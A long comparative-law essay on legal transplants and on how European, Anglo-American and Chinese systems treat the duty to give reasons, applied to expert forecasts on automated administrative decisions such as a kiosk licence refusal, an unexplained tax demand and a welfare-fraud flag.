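The equation gives a country like Colombia (unreceptive, with French-style law, outside the OECD) a score of about 11.7. The same country would score about 14.7 if it had been receptive to the law it borrowed. The penalty for unreceptive borrowing is 70% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, compared with 48% for belonging to the French family. Countries that were receptive to borrowed law did about as well as the countries where the law originated.

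This last result conflicts with Watson's view that a borrowed rule needs no particular fit with its new society. The result is compatible with Teubner's view, because the index measures how well law works, not what it means. Judges in a receptive country could read a borrowed code in their own way and still run good courts.

The study also linked legality to national income. It estimated that Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if the country had been a receptive transplant. The estimate assumes that better courts make countries richer, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

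### How far to trust the result

The result depends on which countries count as unreceptive, and the scholars who classified them could see how those countries had turned out. Turkey is in the unreceptive group, although it was one of Watson's examples of successful borrowing. So are Singapore and Hong Kong, which had become rich by the 1990s. The paper also lists Sri Lanka as a French-law country, while its own table puts it under English common law. But the finding does not depend on a few doubtful cases, since the penalty grew to 3.465 when Berkowitz and colleagues recoded Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive.

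Wealth is a more serious problem, because legality and income per head have a correlation of 0.906. Good courts may make a country rich, but the causation may also run the other way, since rich countries can afford good courts. The regressions don't control for how rich each country was when it received its law. They do include OECD membership, but only four of the twenty-eight unreceptive transplants were members by the start of 1994, compared with eighteen of the other twenty-one countries. That leaves few cases for separating the effect of an unreceptive transplant from that of OECD membership.

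Berkowitz and colleagues replied that OECD membership was not just a stand-in for wealth, because it had no separate link with income once they accounted for legality. But it did have one when they checked their results with different ratings, from 1997 and 1998. The transplant penalty still appeared in that check, at 87% of a standard deviation.

Colonial history causes a similar difficulty. In *Legal Origin or Colonial History?*, Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues (2011) found that among countries that did not choose their legal family, legal family was almost perfectly correlated with the colonising power's policies. They were criticising La Porta's theory, but the same doubt applies to the transplant study. British settlers brought capital and trading connections to Australia as well as knowledge of English law, and any of these could have helped the courts there.

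Most of these countries received their law in the nineteenth century, so the evidence from them may also be less relevant to newer kinds of law. *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of countries and found that two from the same legal family tended to have similar property laws. It found no clear tendency for their antitrust laws to be similar, and most of those laws date from after 1990. Countries drafting a newer kind of law may look to whichever regulator leads the field, or to bodies such as the EU and the OECD. AI law is newer still, so nineteenth-century ties are probably a poor guide to its content, though they could still affect how well courts apply it.

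The study contains no data on transparency laws. Its five ratings describe a whole legal system, and a country with slow commercial courts might still have an excellent information commissioner. In *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, Bakardjieva Engelbrekt considers the study the most effective critique of La Porta's theory but warns that such scores are often second-hand judgments from think tanks and interest organisations.

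The study also did not measure demand for law directly. It recorded how countries received their law and how their institutions performed about a century later, and inferred what happened in between. *Evolution of Corporate Law and the Transplant Effect* (Pistor, Keinan and colleagues, 2003), a comparison of six countries, provides some support for this inference. Company law in the transplant countries often stayed the same for long periods and then changed radically or erratically, as one would expect if local lawyers were not developing it case by case.

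The study is good evidence that careless borrowing and weak legal institutions tend to occur together, but much weaker evidence that the borrowing caused the weakness or that either would affect a single new statute.

### Copying for other reasons

Berkowitz and colleagues advise governments to borrow from countries with a similar legal heritage, or to invest heavily in legal information and training before they adopt a foreign law. This advice assumes that the government wants the law to work, which Schauer (2000) questioned in *The Politics and Incentives of Legal Transplantation*. He observed that most writers thought countries chose foreign laws mainly for their expected effectiveness. He suggested that political, economic and reputational incentives also shape which laws move and where, and that these incentives affect supplying countries and third parties such as NGOs as well as receiving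 countries. He presented these ideas as hypotheses and proposed ways to test them.

Countries can have clear incentives to adopt foreign law. Graziadei wrote in 2006 that the World Bank had supported 330 rule-of-law projects since 1990, at a cost of almost $3 billion. Lenders often attach conditions to such help, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe had to change their laws to join the EU. Prestige can be enough without any money, and Graziadei uses it to explain the influence of German criminal law theory on American scholars.

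A government that copies an AI law to please a lender or look modern gets most of its reward when the law passes. Staffing a regulator afterwards costs money and may expose the government's own use of AI. If Schauer is right, the number of countries with AI transparency laws reflects diplomacy more than the likelihood that anyone will receive an explanation. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council that still does not exist, according to Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. This is consistent with Schauer's suspicion, but the government may instead have meant well and run short of money or attention.

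However, the motive for enacting a law doesn't determine how it is later used, because once a right is law, people the government never had in mind can use it.

### A railway in Kenya

Foreign models can also put pressure on a country's law when the country has not borrowed a statute. Keller (2025), in *From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants*, argues that research on transplants offers little help in understanding China's influence abroad. Chinese leaders say they do not want to change their partners' legal systems, but China's growing economic presence seems to affect those systems anyway. Keller adapts Teubner's term "irritant" to describe a policy that a country takes from foreign examples and that then puts pressure on the country's law.

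Keller studies the Madaraka Express, a Chinese-funded railway in Kenya that cost nearly $3.3 billion. He finds that the policies behind it caused controversy because they clashed with features of the legal system that many Kenyans value. Kenyan law also forced changes to some of the policies.

Legal challenges over the railway have had mixed results. The Law Society of Kenya and others challenged how the state awarded the contract, but the Supreme Court of Kenya (2023) set aside a Court of Appeal judgment against the procurement. Two activists, Khelef Khalifa and Wanjiru Gikonyo, separately demanded to see the railway contracts, and in May 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld an order that the state release the documents (allAfrica, 2026). The judges held that general references to national security, foreign relations and confidentiality clauses were not enough to justify secrecy, and that citizens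 need not say why they want public information.

Kenya is one of the twenty-eight countries that Berkowitz and colleagues classed as unreceptive. One judgment can't refute a statistical average, and a court order to release a contract doesn't mean it has been released. Still, activists used a transparency right against the government, and judges upheld it, in a country whose colonial rulers had imposed its legal system. This supports the transplant study's claim that law works when people use it, but casts doubt on the idea that a country's nineteenth-century history determines how much they will use it.

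Like Keller, Erie and Lin (2025) question the older theory, drawing on the movement of Chinese law around Asia. But the theory is still useful. The journal issue containing Keller's article also includes a study of how the meaning of geographical indications (protected place names such as Champagne) changed after China took the concept from Europe. For AI, both approaches are probably necessary. A city that buys a foreign licensing program without copying any foreign AI law may still face a legal dispute over it, because the program has to operate under the city's existing rules on giving reasons and on access to documents.

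### What this position predicts for AI

On this view, the same AI transparency statute will work where users, regulators and courts demand the information and act on it. Suppose two countries copy the right to an explanation and their courts interpret it the same way. In one, charities tell rejected applicants about the right, lawyers take their cases, and the regulator employs people who can tell a real explanation from a page of generalities. In the other, hardly anyone files a request, and deployers soon learn that a standard letter is enough. The difference here comes from how many cases reach the courts, whereas Teubner would look for it in how judges interpret "explanation".

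How well a transparency duty transfers should depend on who receives the information. Technical documentation needs one competent office to read it, while a duty to give explanations works only if thousands of ordinary people know they can ask. Rich countries should find both easier. The AGILE Index 2025, which Pursuit cites, puts high-income countries over 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in how well they can carry out AI rules. But wealth would not be enough, because a rich country whose citizens rarely challenge officials could get little from the same statute.

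Demand may also come from abroad. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at four African countries, notes that an organisation may face demands related to the Act from an EU customer or a multinational parent company even if it is outside the Act's clearest reach. A credit-scoring company in Lagos might therefore write excellent documentation for a European lender while a rejected borrower in Lagos gets nothing.

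The prediction that a law's results depend on local demand can easily become circular, because one can always infer the demand from whether the law worked. A fair test would measure demand before the AI law takes effect, for instance by counting how often people already use freedom-of-information laws or complain to regulators. The prediction would look weaker if countries with very different records on those measures got similar results from the same AI duty, or if national income predicted the results just as well.

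## How legal systems differ on the duty to give reasons

Public authorities in much of Europe had to give reasons for their decisions decades before the first AI laws, and countries often borrowed this duty from one another. The history of this duty can help show whether a legal duty changes when many countries adopt it.

The duty to give reasons is now widespread in written law. In *Administrative Procedure Acts in Europe*, della Cananea and Parona (2024) compared twenty-nine national laws on how authorities must reach decisions. Austria passed one in 1925, partly because it was applying for an international loan. Czechoslovakia and Poland followed its model in 1928, and Yugoslavia did in 1930. Twenty-four of the EU's twenty-seven members now have such a law, which usually requires an authority to state the facts and the law behind a decision that affects an individual. Della Cananea and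 Parona call the duty nearly universal, with the United Kingdom as a partial exception. They attribute such common features to practical needs, the prestige of certain models and the influence of bodies such as the EU.

Legal systems can share a written duty to give reasons that has little effect in some of them. When Poland's communist government wrote a new act in 1960 to remove "bourgeois" ideas, it kept the duty to give reasons. One explanation that della Cananea and Parona mention is that such principles did the government no harm, because no independent court could enforce them.

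### Who can expect reasons

*The Duty to Give Reasons in the European Legal Area* (Opdebeek and De Somer, 2016) compares France, Belgium, the Netherlands and the EU and finds that they sometimes differ on fundamental points, even though the three countries have closely connected traditions of administrative law.

French courts have never accepted a general duty to give reasons. The Conseil d'État held in 1978 that administrative decisions do not normally need them. A year later, Parliament passed a statute listing decisions that do, such as penalties, refused permits and the withdrawal of existing rights. Officials need not explain other decisions unless another rule requires it, and the Conseil d'État reads the list narrowly. When the court judges whether a decision is unfavourable, it considers only the person the decision addresses, so the statute gives a neighbour no right to the reasons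 for an ordinary permit that harms her.

A 1991 Belgian statute requires reasons for all written decisions on individual cases, with four exceptions, such as when giving reasons could threaten external security or someone's private life. The Dutch general act also covers some general policy rules, but it lets officials leave out the reasons if they can reasonably assume that nobody needs them. This exception mostly applies when people got what they asked for.

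The EU has the broadest duty, because its treaties require reasons even for legislation. Opdebeek and De Somer connect this to the EU's limited powers. An EU institution can act only where the member states have given it the power, and its reasons should show that it has that power.

English common law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cane (2015) explains in *Records, Reasons and Rationality in Judicial Control of Administrative Power*. Many statutes require reasons for particular kinds of decision. Where no statute does, a court may hold that fairness requires them, for example because the authority promised to give reasons or usually does. Australia's highest court rejected a general common-law duty in 1986, but so many Australian statutes now require reasons that the ruling makes little practical difference.

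In the United States, the duty to give reasons is usually tied to a hearing. In Goldberg v. Kelly, a 1970 case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court required officials to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on, so that the hearing would not be a sham. But *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) notes that the Constitution guarantees a hearing only where a decision affects someone's "life, liberty, or property". Federal agencies must also explain the binding rules they make. The federal Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to state governments, so the kiosk applicant in an American city would have to rely on state and local law, or on the Constitution if the licence counted as liberty or property.

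### How much officials must explain

The systems agree more on what a proper statement of reasons must contain. Belgian, Dutch and French courts expect it to give the facts of the particular case and reject general statements that would fit any applicant. American and EU courts expect the authority to explain how it resolved the main issues, but not to answer every point.

Legal systems differ in how fully officials must explain their decisions. Dutch textbooks contrast the "decision factory", where officials handle many routine cases and can be brief, with the "decision studio", where they make a single unusual decision and have to explain more. In Belgium, the Netherlands and the EU, officials with more discretion have to give fuller reasons. Opdebeek and De Somer did not find enough evidence of such a rule in France. Belgian and Dutch authorities also have to explain why they departed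 from expert advice, while an EU institution only has to mention the opinions that the treaties required it to obtain.

### Reasons that arrive late

The two fictional kiosk cases ended differently because only one court accepted reasons that the city's lawyers produced during the trial. Real legal systems disagree just as sharply about whether courts should accept such reasons.

Under a rule from SEC v. Chenery (1943), American federal courts can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency itself gave. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without recording why. No statute then required him to, but the Supreme Court refused to rely on sworn statements written for the lawsuit, which it called "post hoc" rationalisations. It sent the case back to the lower court, which could make the Secretary testify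 or could accept new formal findings, provided it viewed them critically. Officials who would rather not testify therefore have a strong incentive to record their reasons when they make a decision.

EU law is about as strict. An institution that failed to give reasons cannot make up for this by giving them during the case, and EU judges can raise the problem even if the applicant has not. In Belgium, the reasons must be in the decision itself. Reasons given in a covering letter are not enough, because a court could not be sure that the official with the power to decide had written the letter.

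Dutch courts can use an "administrative loop", which lets the authority repair its reasons during the case as long as the legal basis of the decision stays essentially the same. Belgium introduced a narrower version in 2014, but its Constitutional Court annulled it the following year. The court held that people must receive the reasons with the decision so that they can make an informed choice about whether to sue.

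German law is also lenient, since it accepts late reasons if the authority actually acted on them. *German Administrative Procedure in a Comparative Perspective* (Pünder, 2013) describes a long tradition of treating procedure as less important than a correct result. The Federal Constitutional Court began to give procedure more weight in the 1970s. In the 1990s, however, many Germans came to see procedure as a burden on the economy, although empirical studies had not confirmed this, and the legislature widened the range of procedural errors that have no consequences. Horst Sendler, then president of the Federal Administrative Court, argued in 1982 that some authorities deliberately denied people a hearing because they knew a lawsuit was unlikely. An authority that can add its reasons later has a similar temptation to leave them out.

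English courts take a middle position. An authority may submit evidence that explains its original reasons but not evidence that replaces them, and Cane notes that the line between the two is unclear.

French law does not accept late reasons where the statute applies, except in cases of extreme urgency or when an authority refuses a request by not answering it. In those cases, the person can ask for reasons and the authority has a month to provide them. Where no duty applies, a French court can still ask the authority to explain its decision during the case. If the authority refuses, the court accepts the applicant's version of the facts. An applicant can therefore sometimes get reasons without having a right to them, but only by suing.

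| System | Who can expect reasons | How detailed | Can the authority add them in court? | What happens if they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | People with a right to a hearing; the public, for binding rules | Must cover the main issues of fact and law | Generally no | The court usually sends the decision back |
| EU institutions | Anyone affected by a binding act, including legislation | Fuller for individual decisions than for legislation | No | Annulment, unless the applicant clearly knew the reasons |
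| England | Anyone entitled by statute or by fairness in the circumstances | Clear, and covering the substantial points | Only to explain reasons already given | Lawyers disagree on whether this alone invalidates the decision |
| France | The person addressed by a decision on the statutory list | Specific facts and law | No, with exceptions for urgency and silence | Annulment, unless the law left no choice |
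| Belgium | People affected by an individual written decision | Fuller for important or discretionary decisions | No | Annulment, unless the applicant clearly knew the reasons or the law left no choice |
| Netherlands | People affected by a written decision, except a by-law | Specific, but shorter for routine cases | Yes, through the administrative loop | Annulment, unless the failure harmed nobody |
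| Germany | People affected by an individual decision | Facts and law | Yes, if the authority acted on them | The decision can survive if the authority supplies them later |

### Why American law demands more

Cane attributes the American rules to the importance of the administrative record, the documents that show how an agency reached its decision. English judges once limited their own power by correcting only errors visible in the record, unless an authority had exceeded its jurisdiction. The record did not traditionally include the authority's reasons. In the twentieth century, judges first expanded what counted as part of the record, and then the kinds of error they would correct, until the record hardly mattered.

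In the United States, the record instead became the basis of judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In the 1960s and 1970s, agencies increasingly made policy through general rules, for which the act required only a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose. The courts interpreted this requirement so strictly that agencies had to build a record anyway. In 1983, for instance, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not discussed amending it.

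Cane traces this difference to the way each country divides power. American agencies answer to Congress, which creates them, the president, who oversees them, and the courts, which review them. From 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, some agencies could make rules, enforce them and judge disputes. This was hard to reconcile with the separation of powers, so agencies needed another source of legitimacy. Americans first found it in scientific expertise and later in open competition between interest groups, and both gave agencies a reason to justify their choices. English civil servants serve only ministers, who answer to Parliament, so their authority depends more on democratic support than on good arguments. The Australian Senate spreads power a little more widely, but Australian officials also serve ministers.

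This account explains the contrast between these three countries convincingly, but the timing fits only loosely. The US Constitution divided power from the start, while the strict rules on giving reasons came in the twentieth century, mostly after 1940. Duties to give reasons have also multiplied in England and Australia over the past fifty years, although power there is still concentrated. Cane acknowledges this problem and speculates that such duties are an easy response to growing distrust of politicians.

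The theory also fits poorly outside the English-speaking world. Belgium and the Netherlands have parliamentary governments too, but both have broad statutory duties to give reasons. Garoupa and Mathews (2014), in *Strategic Delegation, Discretion, and Deference*, similarly found that an earlier theory contrasting presidential and parliamentary systems could explain why American and British courts review officials differently, but did not explain France and Germany. They argue that the courts matter too, because a legislature gains more from judicial supervision of officials if judges are reliable and predictable. Cane's account probably works better as an explanation of why American law is unusual than as a general theory of reason-giving.

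His account supports Kahn-Freund's warning about borrowing rules tied to the distribution of power. A country could copy the American "basis and purpose" wording into a statute, but its judges would not necessarily adopt the Chenery rule.

### What the reasons are for

A legal system's rules on late reasons also depend on what reasons are meant to do. If they are meant to help someone decide whether to sue, reasons given during the trial are too late. If they are meant to help the judge, late reasons may do almost as well. If they are meant to make officials think before they decide, reasons that a lawyer works out afterwards are useless.

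Mashaw finds that American and EU courts justify the duty to give reasons in much the same way, as a means to fair hearings and effective judicial review. Under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), American courts decide which safeguards a hearing needs by weighing the individual's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. They could in principle reduce the duty if it burdened the government too much and prevented few errors.

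The EU's leading case, UNECTEF v. Heylens (1987), concerned a Belgian football trainer whose diploma the French authorities would not recognise. The European Court of Justice held that they had to tell him why, in the decision or later at his request, so that he could judge whether to sue and a court could review the refusal. EU law required France to give reasons even though French courts recognised no general duty to do so.

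But Mashaw also notes that the EU must give reasons for its general acts, even though people can't always challenge them in court, so judicial review can't be the only purpose of the duty. He argues that the deeper purpose is respect, because officials who use power over people without giving reasons treat them as objects. On this view, failing to give reasons would wrong the applicant even if the decision was correct, and it would be harder to excuse the failure on the ground that it didn't affect the outcome. Opdebeek and De Somer broadly agree, and think EU and Belgian law come closer to this idea than French law does.

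Giving reasons may not have the results legislators hope for, either. In Belgium, litigation increased because people began to challenge the reasons, although the legislature had expected people to accept decisions more readily, and sue less, if they understood them.

### What the shared core amounts to

In Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Germany, an official who refuses someone a permit normally has to tell them which facts and rules led to the refusal. Courts in at least the first three countries also agree that a stock phrase is not enough. So the common core that della Cananea and Parona describe exists, and within Europe it includes some agreement on what the duty means as well as on its text.

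The agreement doesn't extend to the consequences of ignoring the duty, which probably matter more to an official deciding how much care to take. Belgium and the Netherlands are neighbours with broad statutory duties to give reasons, but a Dutch authority that gives poor reasons may get a second chance in court, while a Belgian one risks having its decision overturned. People with similar rights on paper therefore have different chances of overturning a refusal, which is unexpected under the convergence position.

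Teubner would find some support in Germany, where the lenient rules fit an old preference for correct results over correct procedure. Belgium is a harder case for him because its legislature was willing to adopt the administrative loop, but a constitutional ruling prevented it.

The survey of procedure acts does not show how often officials comply with the duty or how often people insist on it, so it is not a test of the view that results depend on the receiving country. The evidence from communist Poland is at least consistent with that view. A country that copies a duty to give reasons can probably expect its courts to recognise a bad explanation, but whether its officials write a good one the first time may depend on procedural rules it has not copied.

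## One automated decision judged under eleven legal systems

The duty to give reasons assumes that the official had reasons for the decision. If a program recommends rejecting an application and the official simply agrees, there may be nothing to write down except the program's advice. Few courts have dealt with this situation, so the project that the kiosk case comes from asked experts to predict what courts would do. Their answers, which the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published in 2026, cover seven EU member states (Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), the EU's own institutions, the United Kingdom, China and the United States.

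### How the experts reached their answers

The kiosk refusal is one of seven invented cases. Della Cananea's *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (2026) explains that a case was usable only if its facts could in theory arise in all eleven legal systems. At least one case was based on a real dispute. In it, a restaurant owner applies online for pandemic aid, and the website shows her a page stating that she does not qualify. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* describes a similar incident in Amsterdam, where the authority denied that such a response was a decision until a court overruled it.

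Cases like this reveal rules that a comparison of AI statutes would miss, such as whether a judge who rejects a decision can also replace it. But the answers are forecasts, usually by one or two people per system. The Estonian expert knows of no Estonian case in which a program decided without any human involvement. The German contributors say that no German court or legislature has settled whether disclosing a program's code would count as giving reasons. The facts also fit some systems badly. The EU does not license kiosks, so its expert reasoned from how EU bodies authorise products.

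The experts did not always read the case the same way. Conticelli calls the kiosk refusal semi-automated because the program only advised the city. The German contributors treat it as fully automated because the program had weighed the factors, and in Germany that classification changes the result. Some of the apparent differences between legal systems may therefore come from how each expert read the case.

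### The kiosk refusal

The city's program considers population density, traffic, the area's economic conditions and the applicant's personal and professional circumstances. The city refuses the applicant a licence without giving real reasons, and also refuses to let her see the program. She challenges both refusals in court.

The table lists the predictions in Zußner and Wang, where some experts left a question open. The missing answers for France and Spain come from Ferrari Zumbini's concluding chapter for the project, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, and from the ordinary French rules on late reasons.

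| System | Would a court annul the refusal? | Would she see the source code? | Could the city add reasons later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes, and the court would decide the application itself | Only if it is in the case file | Not the reasons it owed at the start, though it may make new arguments |
| China | Probably | Yes, unless secrecy prevails | No |
| Estonia | If the city ignored relevant circumstances | Probably, online | Unsettled |
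| EU institutions | Yes | Unsettled, but the court could order an explanation of the program's logic | No |
| France | Probably | Yes | Generally no |
| Germany | Yes, unless the law rules out a licence for her anyway | Probably not, and the question hardly arises | Not to cure unlawful automation |
| Italy | Probably | Yes | It may explain, but this might not save the refusal |
| Netherlands | Yes, but the refusal could stay in force | Not necessarily | Yes |
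| Spain | Probably | Yes, after a 2025 judgment | Perhaps, but the refusal would probably still fall |
| United Kingdom | Probably, on the orthodox approach | Uncertain | To clarify reasons, and perhaps more in an exceptional case |
| United States | If she has a right to reasons | Unlikely if a private company wrote it | No |

Almost nobody thinks that "the program advised against it" is an adequate reason. Wang supports the Chinese prediction with a 2021 judgment. The city of Yuyao had refused a licence for a bottled-gas business, arguing that the explosive gas threatened public safety. The provincial high court ruled against the city because it had not shown that the application failed any legal condition. China's highest court then published the judgment in its gazette, a sign of approval. In the kiosk case, a vague appeal to the public interest would probably fail too.

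The Estonian expert is a partial exception. She suggests that a city might be able to show that the program itself considered everything relevant, in which case nobody would have to add human reasoning. The closest real cases she discusses concern forestry permits. In 2022 a court in Tallinn accepted automated checks of notices to fell trees because the program only checked notices against the rules and referred problem cases to an official.

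### Reasons or documents

The experts disagree most about whether the applicant would see the source code. Austria and Italy apply the same EU privacy law, but an applicant in Rome would see the code and one in Vienna probably would not.

The Austrian expert thinks that to understand the refusal, the applicant has to know which factors counted against her, and that she can learn this without the code. The court may ask the city for the code, but the city cannot hand it over if it is an official secret.

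Italian judges started from the right to see documents. Under Law 241 of 1990, the general law on administrative procedure, people can see administrative documents in which they have a concrete interest. In 2017 the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, applied this right to the software that assigned teachers to schools. The education ministry had released only a description of the algorithm, arguing that the code was not an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected it. The court found the description inadequate. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, added that companies accept the transparency required of such tools when they supply them to public authorities.

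The Italian courts built these rules with little help from the legislature. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) report in *Italy* that no Italian statute defines an automated administrative decision. However, Law 132, enacted in September 2025, requires public authorities to make the workings of their AI understandable and its use traceable, and it keeps a human solely responsible for the decision.

France reached much the same position on code through legislation. Since 2016, its statute on relations between the public and the administration has classified source code as an administrative document. An applicant can also ask how much the program influenced the decision, what data it used and what weight it gave to each factor in her case. The Constitutional Council has added that an authority must have enough control over a program, and over how it changes, to explain in detail how it treated the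 person. A program that keeps adjusting itself might not meet that condition.

Since 2017 German law has allowed full automation of an administrative decision only where the authority has no discretion. Deciding on a kiosk licence involves weighing factors, so the refusal is unlawful whether or not anyone can explain it. The German contributors doubt that disclosing the code would help even if such automation were legal, because neither the applicant nor the judge could read it. If the program was too opaque for the city to identify the factors that had decided the case, the court would forbid the city to use it when deciding again.

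China combines a right to the code with broad exceptions. The city must disclose the program unless it can show that the code is a state or trade secret. If a private company owns the code, the court weighs the company's interest against the public interest in openness. But Wang holds that the factors the program uses and a general account of its logic can never be secret, because the city could otherwise decide licences without anyone outside being able to see how.

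A Chinese applicant may not get even this much. Ferrari Zumbini knows of no case in which a citizen has obtained information about a public authority's algorithm through a Chinese court. She also describes how, in 2022, officials in Henan province misused their control of the health-code software by giving red codes to people who were planning to protest about a financial scandal, which stopped them from travelling.

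In a 2018 judgment on AERIUS, a program for calculating nitrogen pollution, the highest Dutch administrative court held that an authority must disclose the inputs it chose for a decision. The authority need not automatically publish standard data such as the complete dataset, but an applicant can also get this data if she asks in time and explains why her appeal needs it. A well-advised applicant would therefore probably get more data than an applicant who did not know what to request.

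In the United States, much depends on who wrote the program. If a private company did, the American contributors expect trade-secret law to defeat the applicant. They cite State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court let a company keep secret the workings of a program that judges used in sentencing. The British expert is less sure how a British court would rule. A judge could order disclosure but would hesitate to harm a company that had lawfully sold its product to the city. The judge might hear part of the case in private without the applicant, which would create another fairness problem.

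Teubner's theory explains part of this pattern, since judges in each country seem to fit the program into a doctrine they already know. Italian judges treated it as a document, while German law focuses on discretion. But the project may exaggerate the effect, because experts in national law naturally answer in the categories of their own legal system.

A country's position can also change quickly, as Spain's did. Civio, a non-profit organisation, had asked for information about BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether customers qualify for a discount. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. Two courts then refused Civio the code, citing intellectual property and the risk that releasing it would expose weaknesses to attackers. The Spanish expert wrote his answer while a final appeal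 was pending, which made any forecast unreliable. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code, which moved Spain closer to France and Italy.

### Late reasons and a mistaken contrast

Ferrari Zumbini concludes that English law, and to some extent American law, lets authorities add reasons during a lawsuit, whereas civil-law systems distrust the practice. The project's answers don't support this contrast. The American contributors say that officials could not supply human-made reasons at trial. The British expert calls a ban on new reasons the orthodox approach, although a judge might make an exception if the developer could help the city reconstruct how the program had balanced the factors. The Dutch and German rules, both from civil-law systems, are more lenient than either.

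German law lets a city give its reasons late, but this could be harder to do when a program made the decision than when an official did. An official can usually recall why she refused an application, but a city that relied on a complex program may not know the true reasons until someone investigates the program, and German courts do not accept a plausible substitute. If another country adopted the German rule without this restriction, its cities could easily invent a reason after refusing a kiosk licence.

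### Whether the AI Act bans full automation

In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis compares the answers to the cases on tax, welfare and policing. She writes that fully automated decisions are unlawful under the EU's AI Act. If so, the Act would be a much stronger model for other countries than its text suggests.

The Act contains no such general ban. Article 5 forbids particular practices, including predicting crime solely from a person's profile and, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence* notes, social scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not require a person to make every decision. De Bellis herself treats the tax program as outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

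The EU expert whose answer she summarises relied on a principle of human intervention and on recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Conticelli traces the limit to EU data-protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions but allows legislation to make exceptions. In Germany, the stricter limit on discretionary decisions comes from the administrative procedure act. So a country that copied only the AI Act would adopt neither limit.

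The EU expert also doubts that the right to an explanation in Article 86 would cover the kiosk refusal, because licensing a kiosk does not appear to be a high-risk use. The applicant would then have to rely on the older duty to give reasons. A country that copied the article could extend it to licences only by departing from the EU's list of high-risk uses.

### A tax bill that nobody can explain

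*An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a data-mining program designed to detect fraud produces a demand for extra tax and a penalty. The taxpayer had the same income the year before and paid the same tax. The tax authority cannot explain the demand.

The taxpayer could challenge the decision successfully in all eleven systems, but on different grounds. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK would object to the missing reasons. German judges would object to the missing evidence, because a flag from an algorithm does not show that someone owes tax. In a criminal case for fraud, the flag would have no value as evidence. A Chinese court could rely on either ground.

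French law excludes documents from disclosure when their release would hamper the investigation or prevention of offences, so the taxpayer would not see the source code, which would normally be available. The French expert still expects her to win, because the authority has to prove that its correction and its penalty are justified. Protecting her through the burden of proof while the program stays secret is close to what comparative lawyers mean by functional equivalence, but it works only for people who go to court, and those who simply pay learn nothing.

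The remedies differ too. A German or French tax court can calculate the correct amount itself, and an Austrian one must, while a Dutch court could give the authority a deadline and instructions for a new decision.

The EU's version of the fraud exception is harder to apply. The AI Act excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" from a high-risk category, and both the EU expert and De Bellis conclude that the Act's right to an explanation would not help the taxpayer. Authorities would still have to give ordinary reasons. But the exclusion appears in the Act's entry on credit scoring, and a separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The exception may therefore not cover a program for detecting welfare fraud, although De Bellis thinks it does.

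### Fraud alerts and secret risk models

In the welfare case, a program flags a woman who receives unemployment benefit. She must prove that she is unemployed or repay the money and a penalty. Most of the people the program flags are foreigners, and she suspects discrimination.

An explanation of the woman's own case would not reveal much about whether the program discriminates, since she would need to know how it treats others. *Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (2026), the set of answers on this case, suggests that an Austrian organisation could ask how many citizens and non-citizens the program had flagged, even if the code was secret. De Bellis reports that a Dutch authority might have to release similar figures. A German court would not consider the discrimination argument if the woman could not prove that she was unemployed, and Germany's equal-treatment act does not list nationality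 among its protected grounds. A Chinese authority would have to disclose enough about the program's parameters to rule out bias.

Dutch courts have accepted the government's argument that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew which indicators raised suspicion. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declined to order the state to disclose the risk model used in SyRI, a system that combined government data to identify people at risk of committing fraud. But the court also held that, without this information, it could not check whether the intrusion into people's private lives was justified under the European Convention on Human Rights. It therefore ruled the legislation authorising SyRI invalid.

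An American court took a more direct approach in K.W. v. Armstrong in 2023. Idaho used a program to calculate benefits for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The state refused to reveal how the program worked, citing trade secrets. The federal district court held that this refusal violated the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure. The court said the state had to give applicants the proprietary information about the assessment tool and provide a person to help them challenge the result.

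This ruling seems to conflict with the American contributors' forecast that trade secrets would defeat the kiosk applicant. The two are consistent if existing benefits have stronger constitutional protection than a licence not yet granted. De Bellis adds that a program that only flags people and lets them respond is less likely to violate due process than one that demands payment at once. One trial court's decision also doesn't bind the rest of the country. Whether an American applicant could see the program might therefore depend on what she had applied for and where she lived.

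Who may sue can matter as much as what a court can order. An organisation for unemployed people would probably have no standing in Britain, China or Germany, and in France only an individual could obtain the code. The organisation could intervene in Spain and probably bring a case in the Netherlands, while Italian and American courts would put conditions on its standing. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which a program wrongly flagged thousands of families, could be understood only from overall patterns. A family with a perfect explanation of its own file might have missed them.

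### How much the eleven systems share

Ferrari Zumbini finds a common core despite these differences. Authorities in all the systems must, at least in principle, make automated decisions understandable, keep some human oversight and let people challenge them. Access to code and remedies vary widely. Della Cananea reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that AI could have been a worst case for finding shared principles, because each country might have fallen back on its own traditions.

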